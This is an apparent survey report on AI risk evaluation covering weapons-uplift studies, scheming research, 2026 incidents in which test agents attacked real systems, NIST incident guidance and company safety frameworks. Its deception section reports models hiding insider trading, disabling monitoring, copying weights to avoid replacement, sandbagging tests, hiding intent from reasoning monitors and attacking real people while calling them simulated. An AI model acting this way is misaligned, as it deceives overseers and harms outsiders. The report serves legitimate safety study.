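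A real attempt might be easier or harder than the study's tasks. An attacker would have to buy materials, set up a laboratory and join the tasks into one project, none of which the volunteers had to do. But the volunteers could not study outside their sessions and had to stop after eight weeks, limits an attacker would not face. Two funders, Sentinel Bio and the AI companies' Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues say neither had authority over the design. The researchers registered the main measure before the work began and scored samples without knowing which group had produced them.

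*LLM novice uplift on dual-use in silico biology tasks* (2026), from the same month, reported a very different result for tasks done on a computer. He, Shaaban and colleagues, mostly from Scale AI and SecureBio, gave novices eight sets of biosecurity problems and up to 13 hours for the hardest ones. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them.

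That entire interval lies above Hong and colleagues' best estimate for the laboratory. The experiments differ in more than their setting, but the obvious reading is that models already help novices a great deal with answering questions and much less with laboratory work. Question-and-answer tests are therefore a poor measure of the ability to make a weapon, even when people take them and not just models.

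### Companies acted on the written tests

AI companies assessed this risk without waiting for laboratory studies. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports that in early 2025 the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model approached, and in some cases exceeded, human scores on biology questions. In a small controlled study, novices with a model planned weapons-related tasks better than those without one. But even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail, and outside experts disagreed about how much the model had improved.

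In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards that includes filters against weapons questions and better protection for the model's weights. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for these safeguards. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological capability, which also brings extra safeguards, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

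In both cases, the model's good scores on written tests meant that the company could no longer make the usual argument for a release without special safeguards, although nobody had shown that the model would help a real attacker. Hong and colleagues' volunteers started work about a month after Anthropic's decision and were still in the laboratory when OpenAI made its own. Claude Opus 4 was among the models they used, so their trial is the closest thing to a check on Anthropic's judgement. It did not find the substantial uplift that the safeguards are meant to prevent, but it was too small to show that Anthropic had been wrong.

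By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for these weapons. CB-1 covers help with known types, for which Anthropic maintains safeguards, and CB-2 covers help with new types. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the models had not reached CB-2, but said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This warning is about capable groups, whereas in the 2023 scenario the danger came from people with no training. A trial with undergraduates provides very little evidence about how much a model would help capable groups.

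### Is precaution justified?

The argument for acting early is that unnecessary filters would annoy some biologists but a company could relax them later, whereas omitting filters that were needed could lead to a pandemic. This argument is stronger for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the weights after release.

Laboratory trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their last session, and OpenAI released GPT-5 while the volunteers were still at work. A company that waited for such evidence would always be making decisions about its previous models. Written tests are quick enough to keep up with new releases, and they are still somewhat informative. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined how well individual questions separate stronger models from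 weaker ones. Many questions no longer do, but recent models have improved most on hard tasks that, in theory, matter for real risks.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue from worked examples that current models can guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. RAND published their paper a little over a year after its own red-team study had found no measurable change in risk. The models had improved in the meantime, but the two papers also rely on different kinds of evidence. Worked examples can show that a model supplies knowledge, but not that a novice could use it, which is where most of Hong and colleagues' volunteers failed.

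*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the studies then available and concluded that they did not support popular concerns about AI and biological weapons. It called for more rigorous tests and clearer theories of how a model would add to the danger. The laboratory trial has since provided a more rigorous test, and its result gives the sceptics some support. Precautions can also hinder useful research, because knowledge that could help an attacker often also helps people develop vaccines. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) acknowledges this overlap.

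Sceptics also ask developers to measure marginal risk, meaning the danger that a new model adds to what people can already get. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, tested a new coding model on 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biology and 408 about chemistry, all covering knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model answered 78% of the biology questions and 65% of the chemistry questions correctly. Three comparable models that anyone could already download did better on both, and the best scored 86% and 76%. Someone looking for dangerous knowledge would thus gain little from the new release.

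It is reasonable to release one model because it is about as capable as the last one, but this argument becomes dangerous when every developer uses it. Small increases in capability can add up to a large increase in risk that no developer had to justify. Comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet avoids this problem, because that baseline does not rise with each new model. The evidence so far justifies putting filters on the most capable models, since filters are fairly cheap and easy to reverse, but it has not shown that these models put biological weapons in the hands of novices.

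### A chemistry test with the US government

Nearly all of this work concerns biology, although companies usually set a single threshold for biological and chemical weapons. *It's time we took chem out of chem-bio*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for separating them. A pathogen can spread from person to person, whereas the harm from most chemical agents is limited by how much someone makes and releases, so a threshold that suits one danger may not suit the other.

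In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions. It is the first from Scale's partnership with CAISSI, the recently renamed AI testing centre at NIST. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, earlier tests concentrated on openly harmful requests. DualChem uses realistic questions whose purpose is ambiguous, on subjects such as designing molecules and making compounds. Specialists compiled the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. Scale has kept the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

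Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically answered around half of the questions correctly. The best scored about 67%. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, said the team wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get from a model. The scores cannot show this because they measure what models know, and the gap between the results of He and colleagues' screen tasks and those of the laboratory trial is a reason not to treat knowledge as uplift.

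The other half of the test concerns judgement. Models often rated the danger of a question differently from the experts, and they usually answered even when they recognised that the question might serve a harmful purpose. Scale had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. A test of accuracy alone would not provide this evidence about safeguards.

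Officials also chose the risk that DualChem tests for. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that the government picked chemistry. Scale provided the expertise in building tests. At least in this case, the outside organisation had more influence on how the government tests than on the choice of risk.

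## Deception and loss of human control

Researchers use the term scheming for a model covertly pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend. They fear that scheming by capable models could lead to loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. In tests for weapons help, the danger comes from the person asking, and testers can mostly take the model's answers at face value. They cannot do so when testing for scheming, because the danger comes from the model itself.

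In this scenario, developers train a model by rewarding behaviour that looks good to them, which may leave it with a slightly different aim from the one they intended, such as getting high scores instead of doing good work. If the model can also tell that it is in training and that its developers would change it if they noticed the difference, behaving well is the best way for it to keep its aim, whatever that aim is. It would then pass its tests and act on the aim later, when it has more access and less supervision.

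Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. They theorized about systems that only pretend to cooperate long before any model could do so. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) called the moment when such a system stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) named this kind of pretense "deceptive alignment" and described when training might produce it.

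A capability evaluation is enough on its own only if it shows that the model lacks the abilities it would need to scheme. A model that cannot tell a test from real use, or keep its lies consistent, is unlikely to scheme successfully whatever its aims. Once a model has these abilities, testers also need a propensity evaluation, which measures whether it tends to scheme. But a scheming model has a reason to behave well during testing, so testers would expect the same good behavior from a harmless model and from one that is very good at deception.

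### Deception enters a presidential order

The scenario reached US policy in October 2023, when President Biden (2023), in *Executive Order 14110*, set rules for what he called a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a model with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many settings, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model that someone could easily modify to do so also counted. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

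- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

All three describe capabilities, so a model could qualify because it was able to deceive its overseers, even without evidence that it tended to do so.

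The order directed the Commerce Department to require companies developing such models to report their training plans, who held the models' weights, how those weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if its training data consisted mainly of biological sequences.

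The definition included deception, but the reporting duty did not list it. NIST was to write guidance on red-teaming, and until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had not tested its model for deception had nothing to report on it.

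Officials were also unsure what to make of the risk. The *Glossary* in a report on openly downloadable models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration repeats the definition, but describes evasion of human control in a footnote as an "as-yet speculative risk". The agency thought that loss of control would probably require more capable systems than existed at the time, with more permissions and resources than people then gave them. It concluded that it could not yet discuss the subject in depth.

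That footnote is evidence of where the third example came from. Older national security work does not explain it well, and no incident had forced officials to consider the subject. Shevlane and colleagues had listed deception as a dangerous capability five months before the order. Safety research is therefore the most likely source, although the order cites no source for the example. The idea could have reached the drafters through a company or an adviser as easily as through a paper.

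President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty after less than 15 months.

### Apollo Research's tests

Days after Biden signed the order, Apollo Research presented a demonstration at Britain's AI Safety Summit. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) describe it in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*. They had GPT-4 act as a stock trader for a simulated company that was doing badly, with a manager who wanted better results. The model then received an inside tip about a coming merger. Management had made clear that it disapproved of insider trading, but GPT-4 often made the trade anyway. Although nobody had told it to lie, it consistently hid the real reason in its reports to its manager and pointed to something like market trends.

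The demonstration showed that the behaviour could occur, but not how often a model would do the same in a real office, because Apollo had designed the situation to produce it.

Apollo later tested models for their developers before release. Its main set of tests appears in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, Schoen and colleagues, 2024). The testers gave each model a goal, usually with an instruction to pursue it above everything else, and let it discover from files in its working environment that people intended something different. In one of the six tests, the model found out that a new model was about to replace it and could copy its own weights to the new model's server. Five models schemed in at least one test. OpenAI's o1 was the most persistent. After scheming, it kept up the deception in more than 85% of its answers to follow-up questions.

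These behaviours were often rare. OpenAI reported that, in the tests, o1 tried to switch off a monitoring mechanism in 5% of runs and to copy what it took to be its weights in 2%. The tests could also affect a developer's decisions. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived at high rates. Anthropic changed the model before releasing it.

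By 2025 Apollo was working with OpenAI to test whether training could remove the behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) measures "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. In one example, the o3 model read that a high score in chemistry would prevent its release and then gave some wrong answers on purpose. The researchers taught models written principles against covert action and trained them to reason about these principles before acting. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, that did not resemble the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

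Covert actions fell from about one case in eight to one in 250, but the researchers did not claim to have solved the problem. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were probably being tested. When the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen that belief, covert actions became rarer, and when they weakened it, covert actions became more common. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test.

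If a model recognises nine in ten tests and always behaves well in those, a 4% rate of misbehaviour in real use would appear as 0.4% in the test results. Nobody knows what share of tests models actually recognise, because they do not always write down that they have noticed a test.

### Are the set-ups too contrived?

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), several of them at the UK government's own testing body, the AI Security Institute, sharply criticised research on scheming. They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those researchers had badly wanted their animals to talk, and they read too much into striking anecdotes. Summerfield and colleagues thought scheming research had the same weaknesses because it relied too much on single examples, described models in human terms too readily and lacked a clear theory of what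 it was testing.

In tests for scheming, the instruction to pursue a goal above everything else is the easiest part to criticize. A model that works around its overseers after being told this may only be following its most emphatic instruction. Its behavior shows that it can scheme, but is weak evidence that it has a goal of its own.

Apollo's defenders can answer that a capability evaluation is meant to draw out the behaviour, just as testers tell a model to hack when they measure its hacking skill. Meinke and colleagues also found some cases of the behaviour without the instruction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately did worse on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would make it lose the ability, although nobody had given it a goal to protect. Conflicts between a target and a rule are also common in ordinary work, so including one doesn't by itself make a test unrealistic.

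The answer is convincing about models' capability to deceive. The critics had the better case in 2025 about models' propensity to do so, because every striking result came from a situation that someone had built to produce it. They could reasonably ask for an example of deception found when nobody was looking for it.

### Agents leave their tests

Several such cases, all from tests of hacking ability, became public in the summer of 2026. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns*, two OpenAI models broke out of their testing environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests in April. Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had similar cases, in which a model exceeded the limits of its test.

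The causes differed. WDEZ, a news site, reports that Anthropic blamed a misconfigured environment at an outside evaluator and paused external cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the firm unintentionally left internet access open in some of its test environments, and that models then attacked real systems. Irregular was formerly called Pattern Labs, where Gekker and colleagues wrote their guide to designing such tests. The guide covered how internet access affects realism and cheating, and these cases showed that it can also endanger outsiders.

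An attack by a model that thinks it is in a closed exercise is a failure of containment more than a sign of hidden aims. In TechRadar's opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga says that the models in Anthropic's cases had been told they were in an offline simulation. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. He puts the real number above 80, but that is his own tally and his company sells security services.

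The British case is the best documented. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise that tested seven models on simulated networks. To measure the models' full capabilities, the institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

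Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are not forecasts, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. The runs were also not independent, since that agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

The institute's own mistakes contributed to the incidents. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task couldn't be solved within its limits. The institute also hadn't told the agents what they must not do on the internet. Even so, some agents went beyond the task when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products. That explanation doesn't fit the British case well,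 because a government body discovered the behaviour, published its own errors and agreed to an outside review by METR.

### Did the model know its targets were real?

Whether this was scheming depends partly on what the model had worked out about its targets. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the people it was attacking as simulated characters. If it had good grounds for thinking so, the incident is better evidence about the test than about whether the model schemes.

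*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested how the model responded to evidence that the maintainer was a real person. An agent on a long task works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and had no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation that could harm nobody. Separately, they asked it whether continuing would hurt a real person.

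After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the task. It still attacked, and did so in every sample even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The instruction was in the summary, but an operator would normally put it in the opening instructions, where a model might give it more weight.

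Other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven that Järviniemi and colleagues tested this way often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. In the runs where a model attacked, its reasoning mentioned real-world harm only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the original run. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The two sets of figures come from different set-ups, but Mythos 5 was unusually prone to this behaviour in both.

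Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning". For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers identified 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes would have sometimes supported the conclusion that he was real. An automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning may miss an attack if the model calmly reasons that no real person is involved.

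The institute describes the deception as a by-product of Mythos 5's attempt to complete the task the institute had set. There is no sign that the model was hiding a secret aim or waiting for supervision to weaken, as in the scenario that Bostrom and Hubinger described. But it deceived people without being told to, and outside any test designed to elicit deception, which Apollo's critics had not yet seen.

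Test-awareness also complicated the investigation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, out of these results because it recognised simulations too often. Opus 5.5, the seventh model, never attacked, but they suspect this is partly because it more often noted that someone might be testing its alignment. The newest models are therefore the hardest to judge. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 wrote the same while attacking real people. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't make good behaviour in a test more trustworthy.

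### Redesigning the British tests

The AI Security Institute's general security monitoring detected the agents' traffic on 28 July 2026, three days after the behaviour began. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, and the institute suspended its highest-risk cyber tests. It had resumed most of its testing by 1 October, after carrying out work with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

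Before the incident, agents in these tests normally had open internet access. Staff now have to justify that access each time, and new network controls limit agents to part of the internet. Monitors watch each run as it happens and can block an action. The institute also committed to checking that every task can be solved as intended, because agents seem more likely to break rules when a task is nearly impossible. Its designers now assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and they limit in advance what it could do.

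These changes restrict the agent, so it may score lower than an attacker with the same model would. The institute accepted somewhat less realistic results to protect outsiders from the tests.

It also based a new propensity evaluation on the incident. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges that each give a model the chance to attack people unconnected to the task, and ran eight recent models on them. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made such attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

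The institute had already identified deception as a concern through research, and the incident determined the form of its newest test. When it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it listed the ability to "persuade or deceive humans" in its early plans for testing autonomous systems. It published tests for misalignment in November 2025 and for sabotage of safety research in April 2026. A week before the alert, it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

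### What counts as an "SI control incident"

In October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices. Here "super intelligence", or SI, means artificial intelligence, not a system cleverer than people. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order told federal agencies to use the new term in place of "artificial intelligence".

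The central term, "SI control incident", refers to one or more AI agents taking significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The policies may be explicit or implicit. The inclusion of implicit policies matters for the British case, because the institute had allowed internet access and given no rules about its use. An event can count even if it affects nobody outside. The agencies separately define a near-miss as an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

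US law already defines a cybersecurity incident, and the two differ in the role of the AI system.

| | Cybersecurity incident | SI control incident |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the system | The target: someone or something threatens a system or its information | The source: the AI agent does what it should not |
| Typical question | Did anyone endanger data or systems, or break security rules? | Did the agent go beyond its task or undermine oversight without instruction? |
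| Example of one without the other | A criminal steals customer records | An agent makes an unauthorised payment or contacts outsiders |
| Example of both | An agent breaks into another company's system on its own | The same event |

The definition doesn't include motives, so an investigator doesn't have to show that the agent schemed, knew its targets were real or had any aim of its own. Companies can therefore avoid the argument that Järviniemi and colleagues had to work through, and can classify an event within hours. However, a mistake can fall into the same category as a deliberate deception.

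The agencies exclude from their definition actions that result from an adversary's instructions. They treat an action as instructed if the agent was obeying commands an attacker hid in a web page, or if the action came from a backdoor someone planted in the model. This exclusion separates misuse from misbehaviour, but the two may be hard to tell apart in practice. In the British incident, later agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left in public. The earlier agent's conduct clearly fits the definition. It is unclear whether the later agents acted without instruction, because the definition does not specify whether another agent counts as an "adversarial source".

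The Mitiga co-founder objects in TechRadar that the exclusion leaves out a common way for deployed agents to go wrong, and that the document addresses developers and testers, although the victims were neither. The first objection is fair, but the second is only partly fair because, under the practices as summarized in the National Law Review, companies should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised and share timelines and transcripts with them. However, the document gives those victims little advice on how to protect themselves.

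Most of the recommended practices concern containment, including giving agents only the access they need, monitoring them at several levels, testing the monitors, shutting down affected agents automatically, and restarting them only after checking that the controls work. None of the ten sets a capability threshold or prescribes a test of whether a model is inclined to deceive. The guidance assumes that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses, and advises companies to prepare for this.

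### Incidents, older plans or research?

Work on this guidance began before the summer's events, although they look like its cause. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to bring AI into existing methods for responding to incidents. Its stated concern was that AI systems might fail and disrupt critical services. Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented NIST's task in *AI Incident Management* at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack.

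The workshop programme that NIST (2026) published included a talk by an incident response manager from Amazon Web Services on cases in which a model or an agent is the asset under attack. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the same day, covered how developers, researchers and governments exchange safety information. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, more than 400 people took part, and NIST's later report on the workshop announced a separate document on capable agents that exceed their tasks during training and evaluation.

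The incidents probably had their greatest influence on this narrow focus. The October practices deal mainly with agents that companies are still training or testing, the stages at which the summer's agents went wrong. An agency concerned about critical services would more naturally have started with AI systems in daily use. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying that the practices are aimed particularly at unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards", which fairly describes the models in the British test.

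The references and contributors provide less evidence about safety research. The text cites existing cybersecurity practice as a basis, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its guide to incident response. ExecutiveGov reports that the agencies also drew on CAISI's experience of testing models, and that members of a task group in NIST's AI consortium gave feedback. NIST had planned that group for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents, so it could include research groups as well as companies.

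Research groups had asked for something similar. In February 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS, 2024) urged NIST to recommend that developers of dual-use foundation models maintain incident response plans. NIST published its practices more than two and a half years later, after the White House had told it to work on incidents and several had occurred. The request shows that the idea was already available, but not that it influenced anyone's decisions.

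Shared vocabulary is also weak evidence of influence. Safety researchers use "AI control" for methods that keep a model safe even if it tries to subvert them. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) popularized this usage. But security engineers have called their protective measures "controls" for far longer, so the word could have come from either field.

If an incident happens during training, the agencies want companies to recover in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect later. Conventional cybersecurity incident guides do not need this advice, because ordinary software does not learn to hide its faults in response to repairs. The concern comes from research on deception. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a model for reasoning openly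 about cheating and found that it could keep cheating without writing down its intention. Most of that work took place at OpenAI, so the idea may have reached the agencies from a company they were advising.

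## Company safety frameworks and the laws built on them

The October 2026 practices leave each company to decide how capable a model can become before it needs stronger safeguards. The leading developers set these thresholds in published safety frameworks. The frameworks tie safeguards to test results, an idea that came from METR.

### From METR's proposal to the Seoul commitments

In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, urged developers to adopt "responsible scaling policies". Under such a policy, a developer would name the dangerous abilities that its existing protections could not handle and regularly test its models for them. If a model acquired one of these abilities before better protections were ready, the developer would stop deploying it or stop building larger models.

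People who disagree about the risk can accept the same promise because it is conditional. A company that doubts its models will ever help anyone build a weapon gives up little by promising to stop if they do, and people who expect that to happen soon get a commitment that takes effect when it does. But the promise offers no protection if the tests miss the ability, or if the company rewrites the policy as its models approach the threshold.

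Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company defined AI Safety Levels, which set out levels of capability and the protections each one required. It committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the approach and inspiring its own policy.

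OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. METR's role in these two is harder to establish, because both companies could already draw on Anthropic's example, and in October 2023 the British government had listed "responsible capability scaling" first among its suggested practices for developers.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

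METR compared the frameworks of the twelve signatories that had published one by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight give conditions for halting development. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, at least ten cover cyberattacks and six cover automated AI research. Companies adopted METR's general method much more widely than autonomous replication, the scenario METR had done most to develop. Only Magic, a small company that builds coding models, lists that scenario by name.

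### Three frameworks compared

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share a structure but differ in scope and in how firmly they bind the company.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks with thresholds | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
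| Risks named for study only | Automated research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons (the company evaluates only AI research for now) | Nuclear and radiological weapons; autonomous replication; long-range autonomy; deliberate underperformance on tests; undermining of safeguards | No separate list |
| What crossing a threshold requires | Protections the company plans for each threshold, with progress described in risk reports; stricter measures are recommendations for the whole industry | At "High", safeguards before release and security controls during development; at "Critical", safeguards during development as well | Stronger security for the model's weights, and a reviewed argument that the risk is acceptable before public release |

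OpenAI's column may soon be out of date. Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI was still using version 2's categories in September, when it gave a model its first "Critical" rating for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*).

Two companies can list the same risk and still test for different things. For biological weapons, OpenAI's "High" threshold concerns meaningful help to novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold, as quoted by METR, concerns added expected harm "at severe scale" from attackers with low to medium resources, compared with a world without generative AI. A laboratory study of novices would test for OpenAI's threshold fairly directly, but assessing Google DeepMind's would also require estimating how many people might attempt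 an attack and how much damage they would do.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic has revised its policy often, for reasons that show how hard it was to write precise rules in advance. Anthropic (2026) records that in the first year the company finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, and could not show the safety margin its policy required. The margin was meant to ensure that a model could grow sixfold in effective scale between tests without crossing a threshold unnoticed, but the company's methods could not predict that far ahead. In response, in October 2024 it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and allowed more flexibility.

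The larger change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from more demanding measures that it recommends to the whole industry, and it has dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies dropping the promise as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

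Anthropic replaced the promise with three weaker commitments. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. It publishes risk reports on whether its models' benefits justify their dangers, and it aims to have outsiders review the reports. It also promises to follow its own recommendations for the industry in some cases where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following them. A later revision made explicit that the company can still pause whenever it thinks fit.

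The argument about competitors has merit, because a pause by one company removes only that company's contribution to the risk. But this was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and every other developer can make the same argument. If each company will stop only when it is confident that the others have stopped, someone has to give companies that confidence, and no framework can do so alone.

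### Automated AI research

Automated AI research is the clearest example of a threat model that became a threshold, which a company then reached. In this scenario, a model can do much of the work of AI researchers. Its developer uses it to build a better model sooner, and the better model speeds up the next round. Progress could then become too fast for people to test models and build safeguards in time. Anthropic tracks this risk because it could make all the other risks on the company's list develop very quickly.

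The developer's own staff may also lose track of what is happening. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a filing to US regulators before its planned share sale, warned that it might lose visibility into processes that could become difficult for any group of humans to understand and control. These problems can arise without a malicious user and before any public release, so tests just before release come too late.

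METR built two of the best-known measures. RE-Bench (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) has seven research engineering tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips or using small experiments to predict the best settings for a large training run. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. When both had two hours, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

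Time mattered because the agents produced and tested ideas quickly but gained less from each additional hour. Even so, in one case an agent wrote code that ran faster than any expert's. The tasks also favoured the agents because each task had a clear score and quick feedback, whereas real research can take months and researchers often have to decide what to measure.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), also at METR, then proposed the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, they timed skilled people on mostly software tasks and ran models on the same tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, and its success rate usually falls as tasks get longer. The best model of early 2025 had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps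 faster since 2024.

Google DeepMind used RE-Bench, a benchmark from METR, to check its Gemini 2.5 models against its own threshold for AI research. METR thus influenced how the company tests, but the concern that AI could automate AI research is much older. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines, and AI developers would almost certainly have noticed that their products might do the developers' jobs.

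None of the three companies bases its threshold on a benchmark score. OpenAI's "High" level corresponds to giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI defines "Critical" as either an agent that surpasses human research scientists or a pace of progress, sustained for several months, at which a generation's improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind has one threshold for a substantial acceleration of AI progress and another for models that can fully automate a research team's work at about the same cost.

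Anthropic reaches its threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. Dramatic acceleration means progress at twice the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.

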